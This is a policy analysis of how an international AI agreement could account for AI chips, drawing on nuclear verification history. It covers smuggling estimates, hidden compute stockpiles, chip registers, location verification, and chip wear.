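In one respect, that comparison makes chips look harder to account for than they are. Chips are separate items that inspectors can count, whereas plutonium is a bulk material that has to be measured, including the residue left in pipes. The material unaccounted for (MUF) in a chip inventory should therefore be zero. Data-center chips also carry serial numbers, and their manufacturers have sales records.

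The nuclear inspectors had to rely on the declaring state for most of their production records, but chip inspectors could often check a declaration against the records of a company outside the declaring country. For example, TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, so inspectors could compare its records with an American or Chinese declaration. This would help less with chips that Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures, because both companies are in China. For those chips, inspectors would be in roughly the position the nuclear inspectors were in with South Africa if China cooperated, and with North Korea if it did not.

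Serial numbers help only when inspectors have a trustworthy list to match them against. In 1993 the IAEA team compared the numbers on surviving parts of South African weapons with those in the construction logbooks, and the numbers matched. The team could not do the same for the parts of the country's first demonstration device, because South Africa had kept no record of taking it apart.

Sales records have a similar limit. They identify the first buyer, but owners can resell chips, rent them out or smuggle them abroad, and the number that has gone missing this way is already in dispute. Nuclear material has posed the same problem on a smaller scale. Since 1999 an American program has collected about 800 unwanted plutonium sources from roughly 200 factories, universities and other places, containing a little over 14 kg in total, less than two bombs' worth. Chips number in the millions, and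 a far larger share of them than of nuclear material is privately held.

Hidden chips would also be harder to detect than hidden nuclear material. Baker (2023) observes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Stored chips emit no radiation, and they contain nothing like the americium that inspectors used to catch North Korea's lie with a few samples. A false chip declaration might stay plausible until someone found an undeclared warehouse or an invoice inconsistent with it.

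### Why an old error matters for longer or shorter

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and uranium-235 one of about 700 million, so material that a state hid in 1990 could still be used in a bomb. Chips, however, wear out with use and become obsolete as new ones appear, so an error in a chip declaration should matter less over time.

Chip obsolescence is less reassuring than it looks. Chips become obsolete because rivals buy better ones, and an agreement that halted progress would slow that down. An old chip still performs as many operations per second as it did when it was new, and better training methods make those operations more productive. Chips that a covert project leaves switched off would also age slowly. For a project that only needs to reach a fixed capability, a hidden stock could become more useful for several years before chip failures outweighed the gains.

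The number of undeclared chips that matters also changes over time. The IAEA can plan its inspections around 8 kg of plutonium because the physics of a bomb does not change. No such figure exists for chips, and drafters who chose one would have to keep lowering it as training methods improved. A quantity of unaccounted-for chips that inspectors reasonably dismissed as too small in the first year could be large enough to matter by the fifth.

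Governments would still have to decide how large a residue to accept, because science cannot determine it. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they agreed on did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

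Daley also warns that a chip inventory could show a rival how quickly a state can mobilize computing power and where the bottlenecks are. A government that fears this will disclose less. That leaves more chips unaccounted for and gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access. South Africa had a milder form of this problem. It gave the IAEA its enriched uranium total but would not publish it, on the grounds that all the material was in one place.

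Preparing for verification before anyone signs a treaty would help. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, as when the IAEA expanded from inspecting research reactors to inspecting every nuclear facility in a state. A partial chip inventory could grow in the same way. The cheapest preparation is probably to require manufacturers, dealers and cloud companies to keep their sales, shipping and disposal records well beyond the usual period. Inspectors in South Africa could work back to the 1970s only because the records still existed.

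## How many AI chips are unaccounted for

Most of what outsiders know about missing AI chips comes from investigations of smuggling into China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and prosecutors, journalists and researchers have uncovered a large smuggling trade that evades the rules. Their figures are the best starting point for estimating how many chips are unaccounted for, but many smuggled chips would be easy to find, and a government could also hide chips that were never smuggled.

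### Smuggled, hidden and rented chips

Some Chinese universities buy restricted Nvidia chips through official contracts. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found at least 56 such chips in Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists, for example, a facial recognition server for a smart classroom project at Minzu University of China. Whoever supplied these chips probably broke American export law, but an inspector could learn from the contracts which university has them.

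The same may be true of much larger purchases. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Chinese financing filings about Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. According to the filings, a drone distributor owns banned Nvidia servers in China, which it acquired from an online liquor seller's subsidiary and rents to Moonshot. Moonshot disputes this. If the filings are right, the owner knows where the servers are, and Beijing could list them in its baseline declaration. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so owners would have little to fear from their own government. They might fear American sanctions, so negotiators would probably have to promise not to punish anyone for chips they declare.

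Legally bought chips can be a bigger problem than smuggled ones. A Chinese company could import chips under an American license, move them into a tunnel before the agreement starts, and leave them off the declaration. Those chips would be unaccounted for even though nobody smuggled them. An American company could do the same with chips from its ordinary supplier. The United States has many more legal chips to hide than China does, and Chinese inspectors can't learn anything about them from estimates of smuggling into China.

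Chinese companies can rent chips abroad without smuggling or hiding them. Alibaba, for instance, has rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia from Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China. Fortune (2025) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, intending to build models in data centers there and take them home. Inspectors could visit those data centers, but they would also need to find out what the tenants had trained. Such rentals were generally legal until November 16, 2026, when a new American rule barred Chinese customers from renting restricted chips in large quantities.

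The Megaspeed case also shows how hard it can be to tell which of these things has happened. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025 Nvidia audited it at the US government's request and found about 86,000. The other 50,000 could have been in China, in a rented data center that the auditors had missed, or still in boxes. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without giving a number, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Nvidia's first count missed more than a third of the chips, even though it knew what it had made and the customer cooperated.

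### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

The most thorough public estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI is 90% confident that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and about a third of China's.

Every chip smuggled into China has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user there, so Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips at both points.

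On the export side, it listed the cases of diversion that prosecutors or journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The twelve cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a college student and six chips, while the two largest account for almost 90% of the H100e total. In one of these, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100e, to a front company that passed them on to China. The other involves 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed, about 111,000 H100e.

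Epoch AI then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly mentions only $510 million worth of servers going to China, but it alleges that most of the front company's orders went there. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth went to China, and allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did.

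Epoch AI then scaled the result up to include undetected diversion, and this guess matters most. Its central assumption is that journalists and investigators had detected about a quarter of the diversion, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It based the quarter partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. These crimes may be a reasonable comparison, since catching one offender often reveals years of earlier transactions, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. The export-side estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

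Epoch AI made its estimate for the Chinese end by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024, *Wall Street Journal* reporters counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25, and a *New York Times* reporter found nearly 100 stores and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025. It assumed that each generally sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It used a higher limit for part of 2025, when one seller reportedly handled almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months. It then added chips that buyers import without a dealer, which it estimated at about 18% of the total. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

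Epoch AI combined the two in a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain input. It averaged the draws and gave more weight to the export end, where indictments list specific quantities.

The combined range is probably too narrow. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than that of either separate estimate because averaging the estimates cancels part of their error. Averaging works best when the errors are independent, and these may not be. For example, the Supermicro servers in the indictment may include some that *Financial Times* reporters found on sale in China. Inspection planners would do better to use the wider limits of the separate estimates, roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

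Many resellers handled a few dozen chips at a time, and one told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300. A government that wanted to secretly gather 100,000 H100e in one place would have to buy from hundreds of owners or take chips from the few who had bought thousands, and either would involve many people who might talk.

### Why the published figures differ

An earlier report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. This is far below 660,000 partly because it counts chips, not H100e, and covers only one year. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 chips. Most of the remaining difference comes from 2025, when Washington restricted another popular chip, the H20, and smugglers moved on to Nvidia's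 newer Blackwell chips, which have more than twice the computing power of an H100.

Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate through 2025 and got 452,000 H100e. The three results are fairly close, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its 2024 seller counts and most of its assumptions about sales per seller from CNAS.

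C4ADS reports figures about a thousand times smaller. Besides the 56 university chips, it found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities paid, that is fewer than 450 chips. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in documents, and it expects the true volume to be much higher. Its work shows that particular routes exist, but it can't be used to estimate how many chips have gone through them.

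Trade statistics can suggest that a very large number of chips went somewhere else, but not where. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) reported that Malaysia imported $2.74 billion worth of GPUs, the type of processor that includes Nvidia's AI chips, in April 2025. Grunewald calculates that $2.5 billion worth of servers needs more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, so April's imports would have needed about 110 megawatts, and a full year of imports at that rate about 1.3 gigawatts. AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from a research office that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, puts the country's entire capacity at the end of 2025 at between 860 megawatts and one gigawatt.

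April's imports may have been a peak, since January's were only $1.12 billion. Some chips may have been waiting for data centers to be built, and others may have been legally re-exported to third countries. The mismatch in Thailand is harder to explain, because a Bangkok firm reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers, while the whole country has only a few hundred megawatts of data center capacity.

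Chinese demand for chips in Malaysia does not have to involve smuggling. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, from the Singapore research institute ISEAS, finds that Chinese companies do a lot of computing in shared data centers, where tenants bring their own servers. With these included, Chinese use of Malaysian data centers may equal or exceed American use.

Grunewald, who also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, concluded in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's estimate is only a third, mainly because it excludes chips that Chinese companies use abroad. On Epoch AI's figures for 2025, raising the share from a third to almost half would take roughly 300,000 to 450,000 H100e of rented chips.

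| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled into China | 2024 | 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Compute smuggled into China | Through 2025, partly a projection | 452,000 H100e (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Compute smuggled into China | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| C4ADS | Chips that a document mentions | 2023 to January 2026 | About 500 chips |
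| Grunewald | Smuggled and remotely accessed compute | November 2026 | Almost half of China's AI compute |

Grunewald's total is the right one for judging how much compute Chinese developers can use. Epoch AI's is closer to the amount inspectors might have trouble finding, but neither total is an estimate of how much is unaccounted for.

Newer reporting may raise estimates of how many chips were smuggled. According to *The Information*, two people who know a former Megaspeed executive said she had helped arrange the movement of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more than the total from Epoch AI's twelve cases, although some chips may be counted in both.

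### Nvidia's change of position

For years Nvidia disputed that many AI chips were unaccounted for. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chips being diverted. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

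In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) accepted that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. He also said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. An inventory that relied on manufacturers to vouch for their customers would be weak, because the largest manufacturer now admits that it cannot do so.

*After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received and got evasive answers instead of a number. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centers, which would be the first serious chip inventory outside the United States and China. He also notes that Megaspeed reportedly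 went on Nvidia's internal "do not sell" list in June 2025 but kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, in deliveries that Nvidia's own sales ledger would not have shown.

### Chips that China makes itself

None of these estimates covers Chinese-made chips. Those chips could become the largest gap in a baseline declaration, because all the records of chips that Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures are in China.

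Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. H20 imports account for about 220,000 of that, and the rest is other legal imports and Chinese-made chips.

Outsiders can estimate a factory's output by multiplying the number of silicon wafers it processes by the number of chips on each wafer and the share of chips that work, but the uncertainty in each figure compounds. For example, if a hypothetical factory uses between 20,000 and 30,000 wafers a year for AI chips, each wafer has room for 60 chips, and between 30% and 60% of them work, its output could be anywhere from 360,000 to just over a million chips. If the government declared 400,000, inspectors could not tell whether the declaration was complete or omitted more than half of the output.

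Foreign records could narrow the uncertainty a little. China depends on the Dutch company ASML for its best lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, and ASML has records of how many it has delivered. Those records give an upper limit on AI chip production, but the same machines also make chips for phones and other products. To work out how many AI chips were made, inspectors would need the factory's own logs. If the factory recorded its failed chips poorly, inspectors could face the problem that the IAEA had with South Africa's poorly measured waste, though chipmakers have a commercial reason to record how many chips fail.

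Foreign production records list some Chinese chip designs under misleading names. According to McGuire, the November 2026 rule also restored restrictions that had been poorly enforced on Chinese shell companies that order AI chips from TSMC and Samsung. Inspectors with access to the Taiwanese and Korean records could find those orders, but they would still have to find out who received the chips.

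### What a government could hide on purpose

A government planning to cheat on an agreement would try to keep its chips hidden for years, whereas smugglers do not much care whether anyone finds the chips after they are sold. In its Plan A supplement on covert AI projects, the AI Futures Project estimated that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) by the start of a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins the operation a year before the deal and runs it competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently.

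Plan A also includes several other figures that look inconsistent. The median estimate for the hidden project is 1.5 million H100e, before any allowance for the chance that someone detects it. One branch of the scenario gives the project about 500,000. The 98.5% tracking figure in Astral Codex Ten leaves 1.5% of existing chips unlocated. The figures fit together once they are set against the roughly 200 million H100e that the scenario has in the world at the start of 2029:

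| Figure | H100e | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80% interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Scenario branch | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| High end of the 80% interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Remainder after tracking 98.5% | 3 million | 1.5% |

The 98.5% figure is therefore a cautious planning number, close to the high end of the interval, and the median is half as large. The 500,000 branch is optimistic and differs from Plan A's central estimate by a factor of three.

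Astral Codex Ten also says that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of *China's* chips under audit. This does not follow from the supplement, which gives a share of the *world's* compute. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, so China had roughly 9% of the total at the end of 2025. If it still had 9% when the deal began, 1.4% of the world's compute would be about 16% of China's. American inspectors would have located 84% of Chinese chips, and even the supplement's median would leave 8% missing. Locating 84% is much easier than locating 98.5%, which makes Plan A's estimate more believable but the agreement harder to sell in Washington.

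Smuggling estimates offer a rough check on Plan A's estimate of the share of chips China would hide. Epoch AI's median of 3% smuggled is twice the high end of Plan A's range, but many smuggled chips are in ordinary commercial use and would be declared. Even if China hid every chip smuggled by the end of 2025, those 660,000 H100e would be 0.33% of the scenario's stock in 2029, well within Plan A's range.

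The range may still be too low, because a government could start preparing more than a year ahead. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a follow-up by one of the scenario's writers, proposes finding existing chips by locating the giant data centers, which are hard to hide, and tracing the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Those records were no help in the Supermicro case, where the customer on paper was allegedly a front. Larsen says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

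### A constant share of a growing stock

If the percentage of AI chips unaccounted for stays the same, the number of missing chips grows as fast as the world's stock. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. When sales grow steadily at that rate, the total stock grows at about the same rate.

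Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. If 1% of that was unaccounted for, it amounted to 220,000 H100e. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year and the unaccounted-for share stayed at 1%, the number would be 550,000 at the end of 2026, about 1.4 million at the end of 2027, and about 3.4 million at the end of 2028. A covert project using those chips would have more than fifteen times as much compute as at the end of 2025, even though inspectors were missing the same share. Plan A's figure of 200 million H100e for the start of 2029 implies slower growth, a little over twofold a year, but 1% of that would still be two million.

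A growing stock of chips helps if the danger is that a cheater takes the lead. The AI Futures Project deliberately lets legal compute grow, partly so that a covert project falls further behind. In the branch where the covert project has 500,000 H100e, about half of the world's 200 million H100e goes to AI research, so the covert project has about one two-hundredth of the compute of its legal competitors.

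Under a ban on a fixed capability, the legal competitors' compute does not help. Most of the growth in hidden chips would come before the agreement, because afterwards new chips would go straight into audited data centers if inspections worked. Each year of delay would multiply the hidden stock by about 2.5. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that growth alone would shorten the verification window by about ten months for each year of delay. To keep the hidden stock at 220,000 H100e until the end of 2028, governments would have to cut the missing share from 1% to about 0.06%, which is below the low end of Plan A's range.

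## Tracking chips after an agreement begins

Before an agreement starts, the hidden stock tends to grow as fast as chip sales. Afterward it depends on how many more chips leak out of the monitored supply and how many hidden ones the covert project loses:

**next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − f − d) + L**

Here f is the share of hidden chips that break down in a year, d is the share that inspectors find, and L is the number of chips newly diverted from factories, resellers or declared data centers.

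Suppose a state has hidden 100,000 H100e, 10% of them fail each year, and inspectors find none. The stock shrinks only if fewer than 10,000 H100e leak in each year. If the world's factories made 20 million H100e a year under the agreement, 10,000 would be one in 2,000 of those made. If one in 100 leaked, the stock would grow to about two million and level off. For comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate for past smuggling into China is about 3% of the world's AI compute.

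### Finding the chips that already exist

The MIRI draft has the most detailed plan for the initial search for chips. Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could finish a forbidden training run soonest.

| Clusters above | Deadline for registering them | Time a cluster of that size needs for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | About 28 hours |
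| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years |

The times assume that chips reach half their rated speed on 8-bit numbers, which they process faster than the 16-bit numbers that define the H100e. Each deadline is close to the time a cluster of the minimum size would need to reach the draft's ceiling. Larger clusters in the same band could reach it sooner. One with 9,000 H100e would have until Day 10 but could reach the ceiling in about 31 hours. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to be monitoring every cluster above 1,000 H100e before the agreement takes effect. The draft's treaty text also conflicts with this schedule by giving countries 120 days to register everything above 16 H100e.

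On the first day, inspectors would go to the biggest data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. Over the next ten days, authorities would review several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies and interview the people who build and maintain data centers. Clusters below 1,000 H100 equivalents would then move into larger, monitored facilities, where their owners could keep using them remotely. Governments could also buy chips from owners who would rather sell. Because a small number of sites hold most of the world's AI chips, most chips would be registered early.

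All of these methods apply to old chips, and most rely on ordinary police and regulatory powers. They work best against private owners. A government that wanted to cheat would run its own domestic search and could leave out its secret sites. Scher and colleagues rate mandatory reporting as very useful to foreign inspectors too, but that rating seems too high, since a cheating government would decide what its reports contained.

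### Watching the factories

New chips are easier to track because inspectors can count them before they are sold. The MIRI draft would put monitors at every stage of production, from making the logic chips and memory to testing, packaging and assembly. The monitors would follow each chip until it is installed in a declared data center. A factory that could not be monitored this way would have to stop making AI chips.

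The industry has done something similar on a small scale. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to send employees to watch a production run and account for every sealed crate until delivery, which was expensive. In arms control, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles similarly let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of certain missile factories for thirteen years, weighing large vehicles and x-raying some of them. Unlike missiles, which are hard to disguise, AI chips look much like other chips, so inspectors would have to check designs and test samples.

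Memory suppliers could provide a second count of the chips produced. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which few companies make, and each chip design uses a fixed number of stacks. If a chipmaker received 600,000 stacks for a design that needs six, it could have built up to 100,000 chips. If it declared 80,000, inspectors would ask to see the other 120,000 stacks, whether in storage or scrapped.

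No international monitoring of this kind exists today, and it would cover only new chips. It would also fail if inspectors counted the chips correctly but did not know the real buyers. For example, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made for those customers.

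### Registers, cameras and spot checks

The factory counts would go into a register of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single global register with a chain-of-custody record for chips. Under the MIRI draft, each country would report the location, type and serial number of every chip in a cluster above 16 H100e, and update the list at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Plan A would similarly require government permission to resell chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

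Inspectors would then visit data centers to check the register. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report says inspectors could start almost immediately with current technology, by counting chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart describe the main purpose as making sure that declared chips do not leave.

Inspectors would need to check only a small random sample of chips to catch large diversions. Suppose a country has declared ten million chips but has secretly replaced 1% of them with dummies. Checking 300 chips at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. If the country had replaced only 0.1%, or 10,000 chips, they would need to check about 3,000. The visits would have to be at random times or very short notice, because a country that knew the date could put the real chips back.

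These checks cover old and new chips equally well, but only after someone has declared them. They also require extensive access to privately owned buildings, which governments have not yet agreed to.

### Location checks by signal delay

A chip could instead report its own location. GPS works badly inside data centers, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, so most proposals use signal delay. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. An owner can slow down a reply but cannot speed it up much, so the check can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one.

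*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, estimated that a software version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, so it can work on some chips already in use.

Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University research center, compared signal delay with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other ways to locate chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, about the results. They found only signal delay and physical inspections verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to recommend. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than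 signal delay.

That comparison was about enforcing export controls, where knowing which country a chip is in is usually enough. Inspectors under an international agreement would need to know which building it is in. A chip in a hidden warehouse 30 km from a declared data center would reply only about 0.3 milliseconds later than a chip inside the center. Putting a trusted server inside each data center would help, but the time a chip takes to compute its reply could easily vary by more than 0.3 milliseconds.

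A state is also a more capable opponent than a smuggling ring. It could open a chip, extract the secret key, and have a computer where the chip is supposed to be answer for it. Scher and colleagues expect that security that could withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then retrofit it to tracked chips in one or two years.

A chip that is switched off doesn't reply. Inspectors would notice that it was missing only if it was on the register, and even then they would not know where it was.

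### Rules and products in 2026

American law does not yet require location checks. The Chip Security Act would, and in November 2026 it was under negotiation as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March. That text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips, and the department could choose periodic inspections instead of signal delay. Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be random. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported chip, information that treaty inspectors would want.

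The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not cover chips that stay where they are, or any chips in the United States. The law would help American inspectors in China much more than Chinese inspectors in America.

Rules that took effect in January 2026 attached conditions to sales of certain Nvidia chips to China. According to Astral Codex Ten, sellers must verify who their customers are, make sure those customers verify their own customers, certify the buyers' physical security, and have an outside laboratory confirm that the chips are no faster than reported. These conditions create useful records of legal sales, but they would not show where a chip was a year later.

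Few chips moved under the new rules at first. Nvidia had sold China no H200s, the main chip concerned, by late February (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By November, about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026). An H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100, so this stockpile has nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025. Location checks don't work on chips in storage, so inspectors would have to count them in person.

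Nvidia already has some of the technology needed to track chips. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described an optional software update that uses the chips' confidential-computing features, which protect data while a chip processes it. The same month, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in, but a smuggler would not install it. In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

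China objects to any such feature. In the summer of 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) notes that the regulator cited American experts who had supposedly revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied having kill switches or tracking hardware, but Tom's Hardware's *US senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports that the company admitted it could estimate a chip's location from the delay in messages to its servers.

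American officials secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. This gave China further grounds for suspicion. The Chip Security Act rules out requiring a kill switch, according to *The Chip Security Act* by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. Plan A, however, depends on a kill switch that either government could use. Beijing might accept that if American chips in American data centers had the same switch and Chinese engineers could examine the design. It probably wouldn't accept software that reports only to an American company.

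None of these rules cover Chinese-made chips, and their share may grow. Tang and Tran (2026) found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales did not appear to be weakening China's drive to build its own AI hardware.

### How long a hidden stock would last

A covert project that can't get new chips depends on the ones it already has, and how long they would last is uncertain. The H100 went on sale in 2022, so none has yet been in use for five years. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over about five or six years, but that mostly reflects when it pays to replace them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of computing power falls 30% a year, so a dollar buys about six times as much after five years and 35 times as much after ten. A commercial owner would eventually scrap an old chip to free up electricity and space for a better one, but a state with no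 access to new chips would keep it running.

The table shows how many of 100,000 hidden H100e would still work without replacements or repairs, under three assumed failure rates.

| Chips that fail each year | Working after 5 years | Working after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77,000 | 60,000 |
| 10% | 59,000 | 35,000 |
| 20% | 33,000 | 11,000 |

If the danger is that a cheater overtakes its rivals, the surviving hidden chips soon matter very little. If 10% of them fail each year while the legal stock doubles each year, the ratio of hidden to legal chips would fall to less than 2% of its original value after five years and be negligible after ten.

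If an agreement bans a fixed capability, chip failures shrink the hidden stock, but better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach that capability. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the 59,000 H100e left after five years could do as much as 14 million H100e could have done on the first day. With 10% of chips failing each year, the hidden stock becomes less dangerous only if training methods improve by less than about 11% a year.

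Chip wear therefore adds little to the verification window unless the agreement also slows research. In the earlier example, with an initial hundredfold gap and threefold annual progress, a 10% annual failure rate extends the window from 4.2 to 4.6 years. If a research ban cut progress to 20% a year, the window would be 25 years without failures and 60 years with them. Chip wear is then an advantage over nuclear verification, as long as the research ban holds and nobody resupplies the project.

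Repairs would weaken that advantage. If technicians could restore half the broken chips with parts from the others, a 10% annual failure rate would effectively be 5%, and 60,000 chips instead of 35,000 would work after ten years. The MIRI draft would ban unauthorized salvage to cut off spare parts, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips and have them destroyed. Inspectors would also watch repair shops. These measures would not affect parts that a state had stockpiled before the agreement.

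Covert projects could also get chips from declared data centers if owners reported working chips as broken. If the world had 50 million legal chips and owners reported 5% of them broken each year, that would be 2.5 million chips. If 1% of those actually worked and went to covert projects, the projects would gain 25,000 chips a year, more than enough to replace the 10,000 that a hidden stock of 100,000 loses in its first year. Under the MIRI draft, a broken chip therefore counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

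A country could also replace small losses by making new chips. If each wafer has room for 60 chips, as in the earlier example of a Chinese factory, and about half of them work, making 10,000 chips a year as fast as an H100 would take about 330 wafers, or roughly one a day. That is little more than 1% of the output of a factory that uses 25,000 wafers a year, so hiding chips at a declared factory would probably be easier than building a secret one. Even a tiny secret factory would need advanced lithography machines, a supply of memory and skilled engineers. The MIRI draft would require both the United States and China to approve any transfer of chipmaking equipment, but that would not stop a country from using machines it already had or learning to build its own.

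## Falling compute requirements through better algorithms

How long verification stays feasible depends heavily on how fast training methods improve, and researchers' estimates of that speed differ by more than a factor of ten.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Researchers often express an improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new one needs for the same result. If a model took 10^25 operations to train and a better method can train an equally capable one with 2 × 10^24, the gain is fivefold. The term "algorithmic" is loose, because some of the improvement comes from better training data.

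### Catch-up and frontier progress

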